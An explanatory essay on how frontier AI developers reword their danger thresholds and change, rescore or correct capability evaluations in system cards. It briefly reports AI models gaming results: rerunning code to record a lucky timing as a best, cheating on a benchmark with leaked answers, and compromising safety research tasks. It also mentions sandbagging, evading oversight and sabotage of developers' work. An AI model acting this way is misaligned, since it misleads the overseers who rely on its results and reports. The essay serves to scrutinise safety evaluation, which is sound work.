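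To detect acceleration, Anthropic picks a date as a breakpoint and divides the rate of improvement after it by the rate before it. If the index rose 10 points a year before the breakpoint and 25 points a year after, the ratio would be 2.5. According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, part of an online guide to the system card, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint.

The reworded threshold defines dramatic acceleration as roughly two years of progress in one, a ratio of 2, and most of Anthropic's range was above that. If progress hadn't accelerated, Anthropic could have been reasonably sure that AI wasn't speeding it up. Because progress did accelerate, Anthropic had to investigate the cause, and it concluded that the gains came from something other than AI-accelerated research. hugobowne's *Overview* of the card attributes them to advances by human researchers.

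Anthropic has a good argument for separating the causes of faster progress, because a developer can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more computing power, and neither would show that AI had begun to improve itself. Higher productivity also doesn't speed up progress proportionally, because each extra unit of research effort tends to achieve less than the last. If progress grew with the square root of effort, for example, doubling everyone's output would make progress only 1.4 times as fast.

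Outsiders can estimate the trend from public benchmark scores, but they can't check the attribution, because only people inside Anthropic know which research advances produced Mythos Preview and how much earlier Claude models contributed to those advances. This makes the evidence harder to check than the old tests, where a reader could at least compare a score with a level set in advance.

One model is also very little evidence of a lasting change. The newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, estimated that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, and raised the question of whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Only results from later models can settle that. If Anthropic waited for a full year of doubled progress before declaring the threshold reached, it would avoid false alarms from a single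 unusual model, but two years' worth of progress would already have happened. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to trigger early in any feedback loop, so it can't wait for much confirmation.

### Lists of failures

Anthropic based its verdict on Mythos Preview mainly on its staff's extensive use of the model, which didn't seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic conceded that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for the judgement, because the model does so well on any task clear enough to become a formal test.

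Anthropic illustrated this impression with three examples of the model's failures. In one, the model wrote a tutorial with four factual errors, and the user still found mistakes after asking it twice to check its facts. In another, it gave two confident but contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own software interface behaves, when one quick test would have settled the matter. In the third, it ran about 160 more experiments after finishing an optimisation task, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky timing, and recorded an outlier as a new best.

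These examples are more informative than a bare verdict because they show what kind of judgement the model lacks. But they don't show how often it fails. Anthropic used Claude to find and summarise them from internal reports of problems, and people checked the results. Searching such reports will turn up failures whether the model makes these mistakes in one session out of five or one out of five hundred. Junior researchers sometimes misread their results too. Grading a random sample of sessions in the same way for each new model and for a few human researchers would let readers compare failure rates.

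Anthropic addressed METR's point that a model could accelerate research without replacing researchers. It thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to do so through narrow abilities, because so much talent and computing power already go into improving models. A specialised ability would have to be extreme to double the pace of research, and Anthropic expected its staff to notice one easily. This is plausible, but it again relies on the impressions of the company's own staff.

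Anthropic said it was "increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out this capability for Opus 4.5, and that its case for Opus 4.6 was more tenuous than for any earlier model. It then held its verdict on Mythos Preview "with less confidence than for any prior model". It gave no probabilities with these statements, so readers can't tell how far its confidence fell.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes a similar complaint about the report Anthropic published in August 2026. He approved of the report covering both the absolute risk and the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers are already doing. But he wrote that at several points Anthropic essentially concedes versions of his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. A developer can reasonably keep its conclusion after accepting a minor objection, but this would be easier to defend if the developer published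 how much each concession had changed its estimate.

### The R&D Automation Index

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Unlike a yes-or-no question about replacing a researcher, a continuous measure like this can give warning long before full automation. METR had asked for earlier indicators of this kind.

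Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. A model might rate another Claude model's work too highly or misidentify who made the important decisions in a project. Anthropic could check for these errors by having people rate a random sample, and it would need to rescore some old projects whenever it changed the rating model.

Even an accurate 26% would be hard to compare with the threshold. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the time. Research would then go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), well short of double. This calculation assumes that the 26% is a share of the time the work used to take and that people did the work one step after another. The speed-up could be larger if Claude runs many experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, and smaller if computing power is the main limit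 on research.

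## What happens when the danger threshold itself is reworded?

Anthropic judged both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview to be below its threshold for automated AI research, but it changed the threshold between the two verdicts. For Opus 4.6, the threshold was the ability to replace a junior researcher. For Mythos Preview, it was the ability to replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. In principle, a model that could replace every junior researcher at the company could therefore get the same verdict as one that couldn't replace any.

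Some earlier verdicts still hold after a developer rewords its danger threshold. Suppose a developer raises the threshold from repairing half of all reported software bugs to repairing 80% of them. Any model that was below the old threshold is also below the new one, but the developer has to reassess any model that was above the old one. A new model reported as "below" might repair 70% of bugs, which would have put it above the old threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold instead, models that were above the old one are also above the new one, but models that were below may no longer be. If the new wording is harder to meet in one respect and easier in another, the developer has to recheck every earlier verdict.

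### Automated AI research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 2.1, released in March 2025, it split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold just as it was finding it harder to show that its models were below it. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy updates page that the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy, followed two weeks later. The threshold was gone by April 2026, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect.

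The safeguards changed less than this suggests. Under the old policy, once a model reached the entry-level threshold, Anthropic had to argue that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.1 has a separate threshold for sabotage, which applies once a model could plausibly sabotage its developer's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A model can probably meet that threshold more easily than it can replace a junior researcher. But making the safety argument is now a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic expects to follow but doesn't guarantee it will. Anthropic also no longer gives readers a verdict on whether AI can do a junior researcher's job.

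Anthropic kept the threshold for dramatic acceleration, but reworded it twice more in five months.

| Version | Pace of progress required | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Two years of progress in one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Double | The pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Double | Both that pace and the fastest extended pace it has observed without such help |

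Anthropic gave a good reason for version 3.1. Readers had pointed out that the February wording could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic said it meant capabilities. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement in all. Doubling that pace would mean an improvement of about 81-fold in a year (9 × 9). A model could cross the threshold under one reading but not the other, since doubling productivity needn't double the pace of progress.

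Version 3.1 also changed the baseline from a historical period to an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Outsiders can look up how fast AI improved between 2018 and 2024, but nobody can observe how fast it would be improving now without AI's help. Anthropic said on its updates page that neither of the changes it described there significantly altered the substance of the policy, but it acknowledged in the policy's changelog that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes".

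Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made the threshold harder to meet. Suppose that, on some index of AI capabilities, the fastest extended progress before AI helped with research was 15 points a year. Without AI, progress would by now have slowed to 7 points a year, but with AI's help it is still 15. This meets the doubling condition in version 3.1, because 15 is more than double 7. Under version 3.4, progress would also have to reach 30 points a year, twice the fastest earlier pace. Version 3.4 also requires that the trend "seems likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the earlier wording required only that it "could lead" to it.

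Anthropic said it wanted to detect the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the creation of better AI systems. If AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same rate. The argument is reasonable, but AI would still account for more than half of the progress in the example. If the slowdown ended, progress could accelerate sharply, and Anthropic would have had no threshold for detecting that risk in advance.

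Since version 3.4 is harder to meet, earlier rule-outs under version 3.1 still hold. But a new rule-out excludes less than it would have in April, and the difference could matter. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline pace. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Because 1.97 is so close to 2, a small change in the baseline could change the conclusion.

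#### A threshold met by expectation

Under both versions 3.1 and 3.4 of the policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in an amended stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. If the policy had covered only what Anthropic observes, the company could have kept reporting that it was below the threshold.

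Acting on expectations about future models gives Anthropic time to prepare, but it makes the verdict harder to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

It is also unclear what the determination requires. Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers a model past this threshold if the public version omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. But a determination about future models doesn't clearly place any existing model past the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promising a report on where the company stands against its policy. The threshold may also change again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*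 cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic is considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

### Novel chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns people with basic technical training who want to make known kinds of weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. It began in version 2.1 as a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. By version 3.1, the example was a moderately resourced team with expert backing, which didn't have to belong to a state. Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in version 3.3, in May 2026.

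| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
| What the model contributes | Significant help | A substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to deployment |
| Potential harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
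| Compared with | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic said in the changelog that it wanted the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it called the change a clarification and said its earlier arguments still held under the new wording.

A model could meet the old wording but not the new one. For example, it might double an expert-backed team's chance of making a weapon far worse than COVID-19 by helping the team work out why its experiments keep failing. If the team still had to recruit a specialist for one step, the model would have given the significant help described in the old wording without replacing the specialist, as the new wording requires.

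A model could also meet the new wording but not the old one. Suppose it could replace the specialist at every step, but only for weapons about as harmful as COVID-19. That would meet the new threshold, but the old one required the potential for much greater damage.

The change is therefore more than a clarification. On balance, Anthropic probably made the threshold harder to meet, since it is much easier to help an expert than to replace one. But the required level of harm fell, so an earlier finding that a model was below the threshold doesn't automatically carry over. An argument that a model couldn't help much with weapons far worse than COVID-19 wouldn't cover weapons on the scale of COVID-19, whereas an argument that it lacked a specialist's judgement whatever the weapon would cover both. Anthropic's claim about its earlier arguments could therefore be true even though the two wordings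 differ. Anthropic could have shown this by restating its verdict on each earlier model under the new wording and explaining in a sentence why the old argument still applied.

The new wording is at least more specific. Evaluators can ask whether a team could finish a project without a specialist, whereas "significantly help" could describe a good textbook. The 2023 baseline is also useful because, without it, a developer could compare each new model with what attackers could already do using last year's model. Each model might then seem to add little, even as the total help available to an attacker kept growing.

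### What Anthropic disclosed about its changes

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish each new version by the date it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog. By late May 2026, its updates page also had marked-up comparisons showing the wording changes in versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It had none for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, where the changes were larger. A comparison for version 2.1 would have helped, but one for version 3.0 would have been of little use because Anthropic rewrote almost everything.

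The summaries on the updates page can also omit important changes. In the summary for version 2.1, Anthropic announced that it would reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It did not mention there that it was abandoning an earlier commitment to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Anthropic disclosed this in the fuller changelog, explaining that thresholds don't naturally come in groups and that the commitment would add unnecessary complexity.

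The policy doesn't require Anthropic to apply new wording to its earlier models, and Anthropic didn't do so in the changelog or on the updates page for any of these revisions.

### OpenAI's categories and levels

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) describes OpenAI's April 2025 changes to its Preparedness Framework as the first since the company introduced it. Among other changes, OpenAI stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk and kept only High and Critical. A reader of later system cards can't tell a model with almost no dangerous skill from one just short of High, because OpenAI reports both as not High. To compare an older model rated "medium" with a newer one, the reader can only treat the old rating as not High too.

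Some risks no longer get a level. In its announcement of the changes, OpenAI introduced research categories for areas that could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. These include long-range autonomy, sandbagging, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework, saying it would handle it through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Those policies may well suit persuasion better. But persuasion lost its level because OpenAI reorganised its categories, so its absence from a system card isn't evidence that newer models are less persuasive.

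"High" also came to mean something different. In its original framework, OpenAI planned to rate a model's risk before and after safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), it had said it would not release any model above medium risk. Since April 2025, High has described what the model can do, and OpenAI can release a High model if it has adequate safeguards. A reader who remembers the old rule could mistake the release of a High model for a broken promise. Fortune also reported that the new framework might allow OpenAI to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, which is a real loosening of the rules. Safety experts disagreed about the revision overall, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

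*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, found a gap in the new cybersecurity wording. A model has to automate parts of an attack to reach High, so one that made human hackers ten times as productive, with a person still in charge of every step, might not qualify, though it could be just as dangerous. The critique also called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It described the stakes as fairly low for models that a developer runs on its own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably be discovered first and the developer could then withdraw the model.

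In August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds from a document that largely dated back to 2023. Readers have most reason to be suspicious of a rewrite at this point, because a developer that changes a threshold as its model reaches it can choose the result. But in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI still used the existing framework to judge GPT-6 Astra, and found that it had reached Critical. This meant that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Readers can now compare Astra with any new definition of Critical, and if it falls below that definition, they will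 know that the change in wording is the reason.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its earlier framework took what it called an exploratory approach to misalignment, with warning levels for when a model begins to think deceptively. In its September 2025 update, Google DeepMind (2025) added protocols for models that reach its levels for machine learning research, meaning they could accelerate AI research to a potentially destabilising degree. It said such models could be dangerous even if nobody misused them, because developers would probably use them to develop new AI systems.

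These protocols affect what Google DeepMind does after a model reaches a level. A model evaluated after the update could therefore get the same verdict as an earlier one but face stricter precautions. A reader who compares only the verdicts would miss this change.

### Is this backtracking?

The most serious complaint is about what a developer promises to do once a model reaches a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it couldn't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence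 that no competitor will soon match it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic (2026) defended the change when it announced version 3.0, writing that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished. It added that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. It could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's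 purpose.

The ambiguity is a good reason to reword a threshold but a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause, because a developer can treat an unclear case as if the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also argued that a developer that pauses alone leaves the least careful companies to set the pace, and this argument bears more directly on the promise. People can disagree with it, but Anthropic made the change openly and gave its reasons.

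Smaller changes are easier to overlook. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access who might steal a model. Eight days later, it released Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic argued that the relevant biological threat was many people getting past a model's safeguards, which it considered more likely than theft. The argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing months earlier, when the standard wasn't about to apply.

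Anthropic has sometimes changed its rules after failing to follow them. In 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some evaluations weren't designed to check a safety margin that its policy required. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months and removed the numerical margin. Anthropic argued that the old interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict the margin confidently. Because Anthropic disclosed the failures, readers could see that the new rules were partly a response to them.

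In August 2026, Mowshowitz predicted that if a model technically crossed a developer's threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He also expected developers to act if a model was obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He still wanted them to honour thresholds, even in cases they think shouldn't count. A badly worded threshold could then delay a harmless model by months. But a developer can report that the model crossed the old threshold, explain why it thinks the wording was wrong, and give the verdict under the new wording beside it. Readers could then see whether the revision changed the result, even if they disagreed with it.

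## How do companies explain changed tests and corrected scores?

Changing a test or correcting a score can make two verdicts hard to compare, even if the developer keeps the same threshold. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all changed their tests or how they score them. Sometimes they published both the old and new results and gave a reason for the change. At other times they gave a reason without the old number, or a comparison without any numbers.

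### Google's score on AI research

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) first appeared on 16 April 2025 with no dangerous-capability results, only a promise of a separate report. According to Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025), Google soon published some results, including a score of about 0.15 on its only test of automated AI research. In the version of the card dated 9 May, Google gave the same model a score of 0.73.

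The test, RE-Bench, has seven machine learning tasks that each take a person several hours, such as making a training program run faster. Google left out two that need internet access. A score of 1 means the model's solution did as well as a good human-written one.

Google explained in a single sentence that it had recalculated the result using METR's methodology. It didn't repeat the old score, so readers of the May version couldn't tell that the new score was almost five times the old one. Stein-Perlman explains that the new calculation gave the model several attempts at each task. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on one attempt in six and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.15, but if evaluators give it eight attempts and keep the best, its expected score is about 0.69. A jump as large as Google's can therefore occur without any change in the model.

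Google changed the number but kept its argument. The May version still put the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance on average, and still cited the model's "poor median performance" as the reason it probably couldn't speed up AI research substantially. Both statements may be true of single attempts. But a program can score each attempt on these tasks, so a researcher can run the model many times and keep the best result, which arguably makes 0.73 the more relevant figure. Google should have explained why the argument still held.

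### When Google rescored its older models

Google did better with its hacking tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated server and find a hidden piece of text. It explained in a footnote that it had cut one set from 81 tasks to 76 because five needed internet access. It also showed both the originally reported score and the current score for an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and attributed the improvement to further training and a better scaffold. It didn't separate the two causes, but readers could at least compare the old and new models on the same tasks.

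For its tests of stealth and situational awareness (whether a model understands its own circumstances and can act on them), Google said only that it had improved the tests so much since Gemini 2.0 that the results could not be compared. That explanation is honest, but without running both models on the same version of the tests, readers can't tell whether the newer model was any better at evading oversight.

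Google's tests of ordinary safety give the clearest evidence of how much a method can affect results. Between April and May, Google improved its questions and its automatic grader, then rescored the March model and tested a new version released in May. The figures below are changes relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Negative numbers are improvements for safety violations, and positive numbers are improvements for the other measures.

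| Measure | March model, April tests | March model, May tests | May model, May tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions safely | +12.6% | +4.3% | +10.9% |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7% | +5.7% | +7.9% |
| Violations, text | −3.6% | −7.0% | −8.6% |
| Violations, images | −4.2% | −0.8% | −2.8% |
| Violations, several languages | −2.1% | −2.14% | −1.87% |

Google's May model was much better at following instructions than its March model when both were scored on the same tests. It looks worse if its +10.9% is compared with the March model's +12.6% in the April card. For images, too, the new model looks worse against the earlier card but was better on the same tests. Google warned against comparing the new results with earlier cards and restated the March model's scores, which gave readers a fair comparison.

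### New question formats and more attempts

A developer can also keep a test's questions but change how the model answers them. OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures, from multiple choice to open-ended questions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, still lists "ProtocolQA Open-Ended" among its biological tests.

Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest. With four options per question, it will score about 70% on the multiple-choice version and 60% on the open one. The gap may be larger in practice, since recognising a correct answer is often easier than producing one. Open questions are better evidence of danger because an attacker would have no options to choose from. But switching to them makes scores harder to compare between older and newer models and between companies. Google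 used the multiple-choice version for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its ProtocolQA scores and OpenAI's measure different things. OpenAI at least warns readers of this in its label. A bridging run, which tests the same model in both formats, would measure the effect of the change.

Companies also differ in how many attempts they give a model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, compared what several companies disclosed in their 2025 system cards. Anthropic counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded once in 30 attempts, while OpenAI allowed 12. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts would solve such a challenge about 96% of the time under Anthropic's rule and 72% under OpenAI's. OpenAI often allowed only one attempt on tests of AI self-improvement. The Institute found no mention of repeated attempts in Google's card.

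For multiple-choice biology questions, OpenAI took the most common of 32 answers as the model's answer. This usually helps a model that picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. But a model that picks one wrong answer more often than the right one will almost always fail, even if it sometimes gets the question right.

Companies have both raised and lowered the number of attempts they count. Google's recalculation gave its model more attempts at AI research tasks. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic first planned to count such a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts but later counted only one attempt, though it also published its best runs on some tasks. Anthropic originally reasoned that if a model succeeds 10% of the time, someone could probably improve it to succeed much more often. That reasoning is still sound, and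 a company that abandons it should explain why.

### A flawed test of autonomy

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug-repair tasks, began as a test of programming skill but also became evidence about dangerous autonomy. Anthropic listed a subset of its hardest tasks among the autonomy tests for Claude Opus 4.5, and again for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model released on 17 February 2026. Six days later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing the benchmark, which OpenAI had published in 2024, with SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI said that tracking programming skills was an important part of its Preparedness Framework.

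The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, so the leading models may have been much closer to the limit than 80.9% suggests.

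OpenAI also found that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated. Contamination makes scores too high, while faulty checks make them too low, and the two errors may not cancel out. Faulty checks are the more serious problem when a developer wants to rule out a dangerous skill, because it could take wrongly rejected repairs as evidence that its model lacks the skill. A subset made up of the hardest tasks could be especially prone to this error, since OpenAI found the faulty checks among tasks that models often failed.

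The faults probably didn't affect Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6, which relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on the staff survey. For Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic compared automated test results with those of Opus 4.6, and faulty checks could have lowered both models' scores. The faults matter more for any earlier verdict that depended on a low score. A developer that saved its old results could correct them by leaving out the faulty tasks.

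OpenAI's audit is a good example of how to retire a test. OpenAI published the share of tasks it checked and the share it found faulty, so outsiders could assess the decision. Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Comparisons without figures

Anthropic was much less specific about some of its hacking tests for Claude Opus 4. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had passed two of three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. For Opus 4, Anthropic reported only "generally higher performance" on all three. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Opus 4 must therefore be doing well. Anthropic still said it had ruled out dangerous capabilities, and he found its reasoning very unclear.

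The phrase could mean that Opus 4 passed all three ranges, or that it passed the same two and got further into the third. Anthropic could have said which without revealing anything useful to an attacker. It gave counts for a different set of network challenges, reporting that Opus 4 solved two out of four and Sonnet 3.7 solved none.

Stein-Perlman also noticed that Anthropic had dropped a warning about its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. In the card for Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had called the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out dangerous capabilities. In the next card, for Claude 4, it said that its models were below the test's threshold and didn't mention the warning. Anthropic may have had a good reason to change its mind, but readers who hadn't seen the older card wouldn't have known about the change.

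### Corrections after publication

Anthropic puts a changelog of dated corrections at the front of its system cards. Some entries only fix typing errors or formatting, but others correct scores or factual statements. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected two mistakes in the card for Opus 4.5. It had reported the model's scores on the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, and had wrongly said that it trained the model only on the public training puzzles. It had trained the model on a reshuffled mixture of both sets, so the training data may have included some of the test puzzles. Anthropic replaced the scores with results on puzzles it hadn't used in training. It explained both mistakes but didn't list the old and new scores in the changelog.

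In 2026, Anthropic improved its method of detecting when a model had cheated on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Anthropic found nine more improper solutions in Sonnet 4.6's best single-agent result and marked them wrong, lowering the score from 74.72% to 74.01% on 6 March. On the same day, it lowered the equivalent score for Opus 4.6 from 83.97% to 83.73% because of three improper solutions, so readers could still compare the two models fairly.

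Anthropic published enough detail for readers to find weaknesses in the correction. It marked all nine questions wrong and didn't rerun them to see whether Sonnet 4.6 could solve them without the leaked answers. This probably made the corrected score slightly too low, because the model still solved five of the 11 questions that Anthropic reran, with the leaked answers blocked, from a set-up in which several copies of the model work together. Anthropic also rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent set-up, so scores for other set-ups may still be slightly too high.

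Readers can check the arithmetic. If nine questions are worth 0.71 points, the test has about 1,270 questions. The score with several agents fell by 0.55 points, or seven questions, but Anthropic's explanation accounts for only six. The discrepancy is trivial, but nobody could have found it if Anthropic had written only that the score was "slightly lower".

The corrections are also small. A score near 74% on a test of that size has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is larger than the correction. Anthropic also lowered Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, from 53.1% to 53.0%. These benchmarks measure general ability and had little to do with Anthropic's safety verdicts, but Anthropic gave no figure for the cyber ranges that it had called key indicators of catastrophic risk.

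A one-word correction to the Opus 4.6 card mattered more than any of these scores. In the card, Anthropic had committed to publishing sabotage risk reports for "all future models" that exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. On 10 February, it changed this to "all future frontier models". A week later, it released Sonnet 4.6 with only a short sabotage assessment, explaining that the model was not a frontier model and was no more capable than Opus 4.6 in any way relevant to sabotage. The original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card had included the word "frontier". Because Anthropic quoted both wordings and the older card was still public, readers could confirm that the change was a genuine correction, even though its timing might look suspicious.

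### Do the results support the verdicts?

Besides objecting to missing numbers, Stein-Perlman argued more broadly that the three companies published test results, often strong ones, and then declared their models safe without explaining why the results supported that conclusion.

OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its model o3 did so well on one of four biology tests that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't say why these results put the model just below the threshold rather than above it. OpenAI also said its models couldn't do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, although its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. Stein-Perlman thought that Google's hacking results were low enough to suggest safety,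 but Google didn't say what score would have changed its conclusion.

He also argued that poor elicitation made many scores too low. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic reported 0.21 for one Claude model and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model, so changing the evaluator made ten times as much difference as changing the model. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but didn't explain why. In a more extreme case, outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation and raised one score from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepted that Meta's model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests hadn't shown this.

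One reader defended the companies' very high standards for calling a model dangerous. The reader argued that a model can do well on tests and still be of little practical use, because the tests don't require long-term memory or continual learning. This may be right, but it supports Stein-Perlman's request. A company that discounts high scores for this reason could say so, and readers could then watch for models that overcome the limitation.

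Stein-Perlman wondered whether any of this mattered, because he didn't expect test results to affect companies' decisions much. That seems too pessimistic, since Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 when it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. He mainly asked companies to publish their results, explain how they interpret them, and say what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy.

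### Disclosures that disappeared

A company can also become less open from one card to the next. The Centre for AI Security and Safety, part of the research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four of Anthropic's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. Without those details, readers are less able to tell whether a score rose because the model improved or because it had memorized more of the test.

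In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic reported this in the card, but the researchers thought it had done so quietly, under a reassuring headline. They considered this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. They found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

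Simula also reports that Anthropic added a background safeguard that reduces the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. If the safeguard also applied to outside evaluators' access, they might mistake the restricted performance for the limit of what the model can do.

Outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's best benchmark results because the tests depended on internal software, huge computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. But the researchers found similar practices across the industry, and judged that Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination and comparisons between models than OpenAI or Google. The missing details don't make Anthropic the least open of the three, because critics can more easily notice omissions when a company has previously disclosed more.

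### The cards of late 2026

Stein-Perlman's criticism applies less to the companies' more recent cards. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". It said that recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Readers could see the direction of the change and the reason for it, but not its size.

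Three weeks later, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 was below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. This argument would fail if a later model overcame those weaknesses, so readers know part of what would change Anthropic's conclusion.

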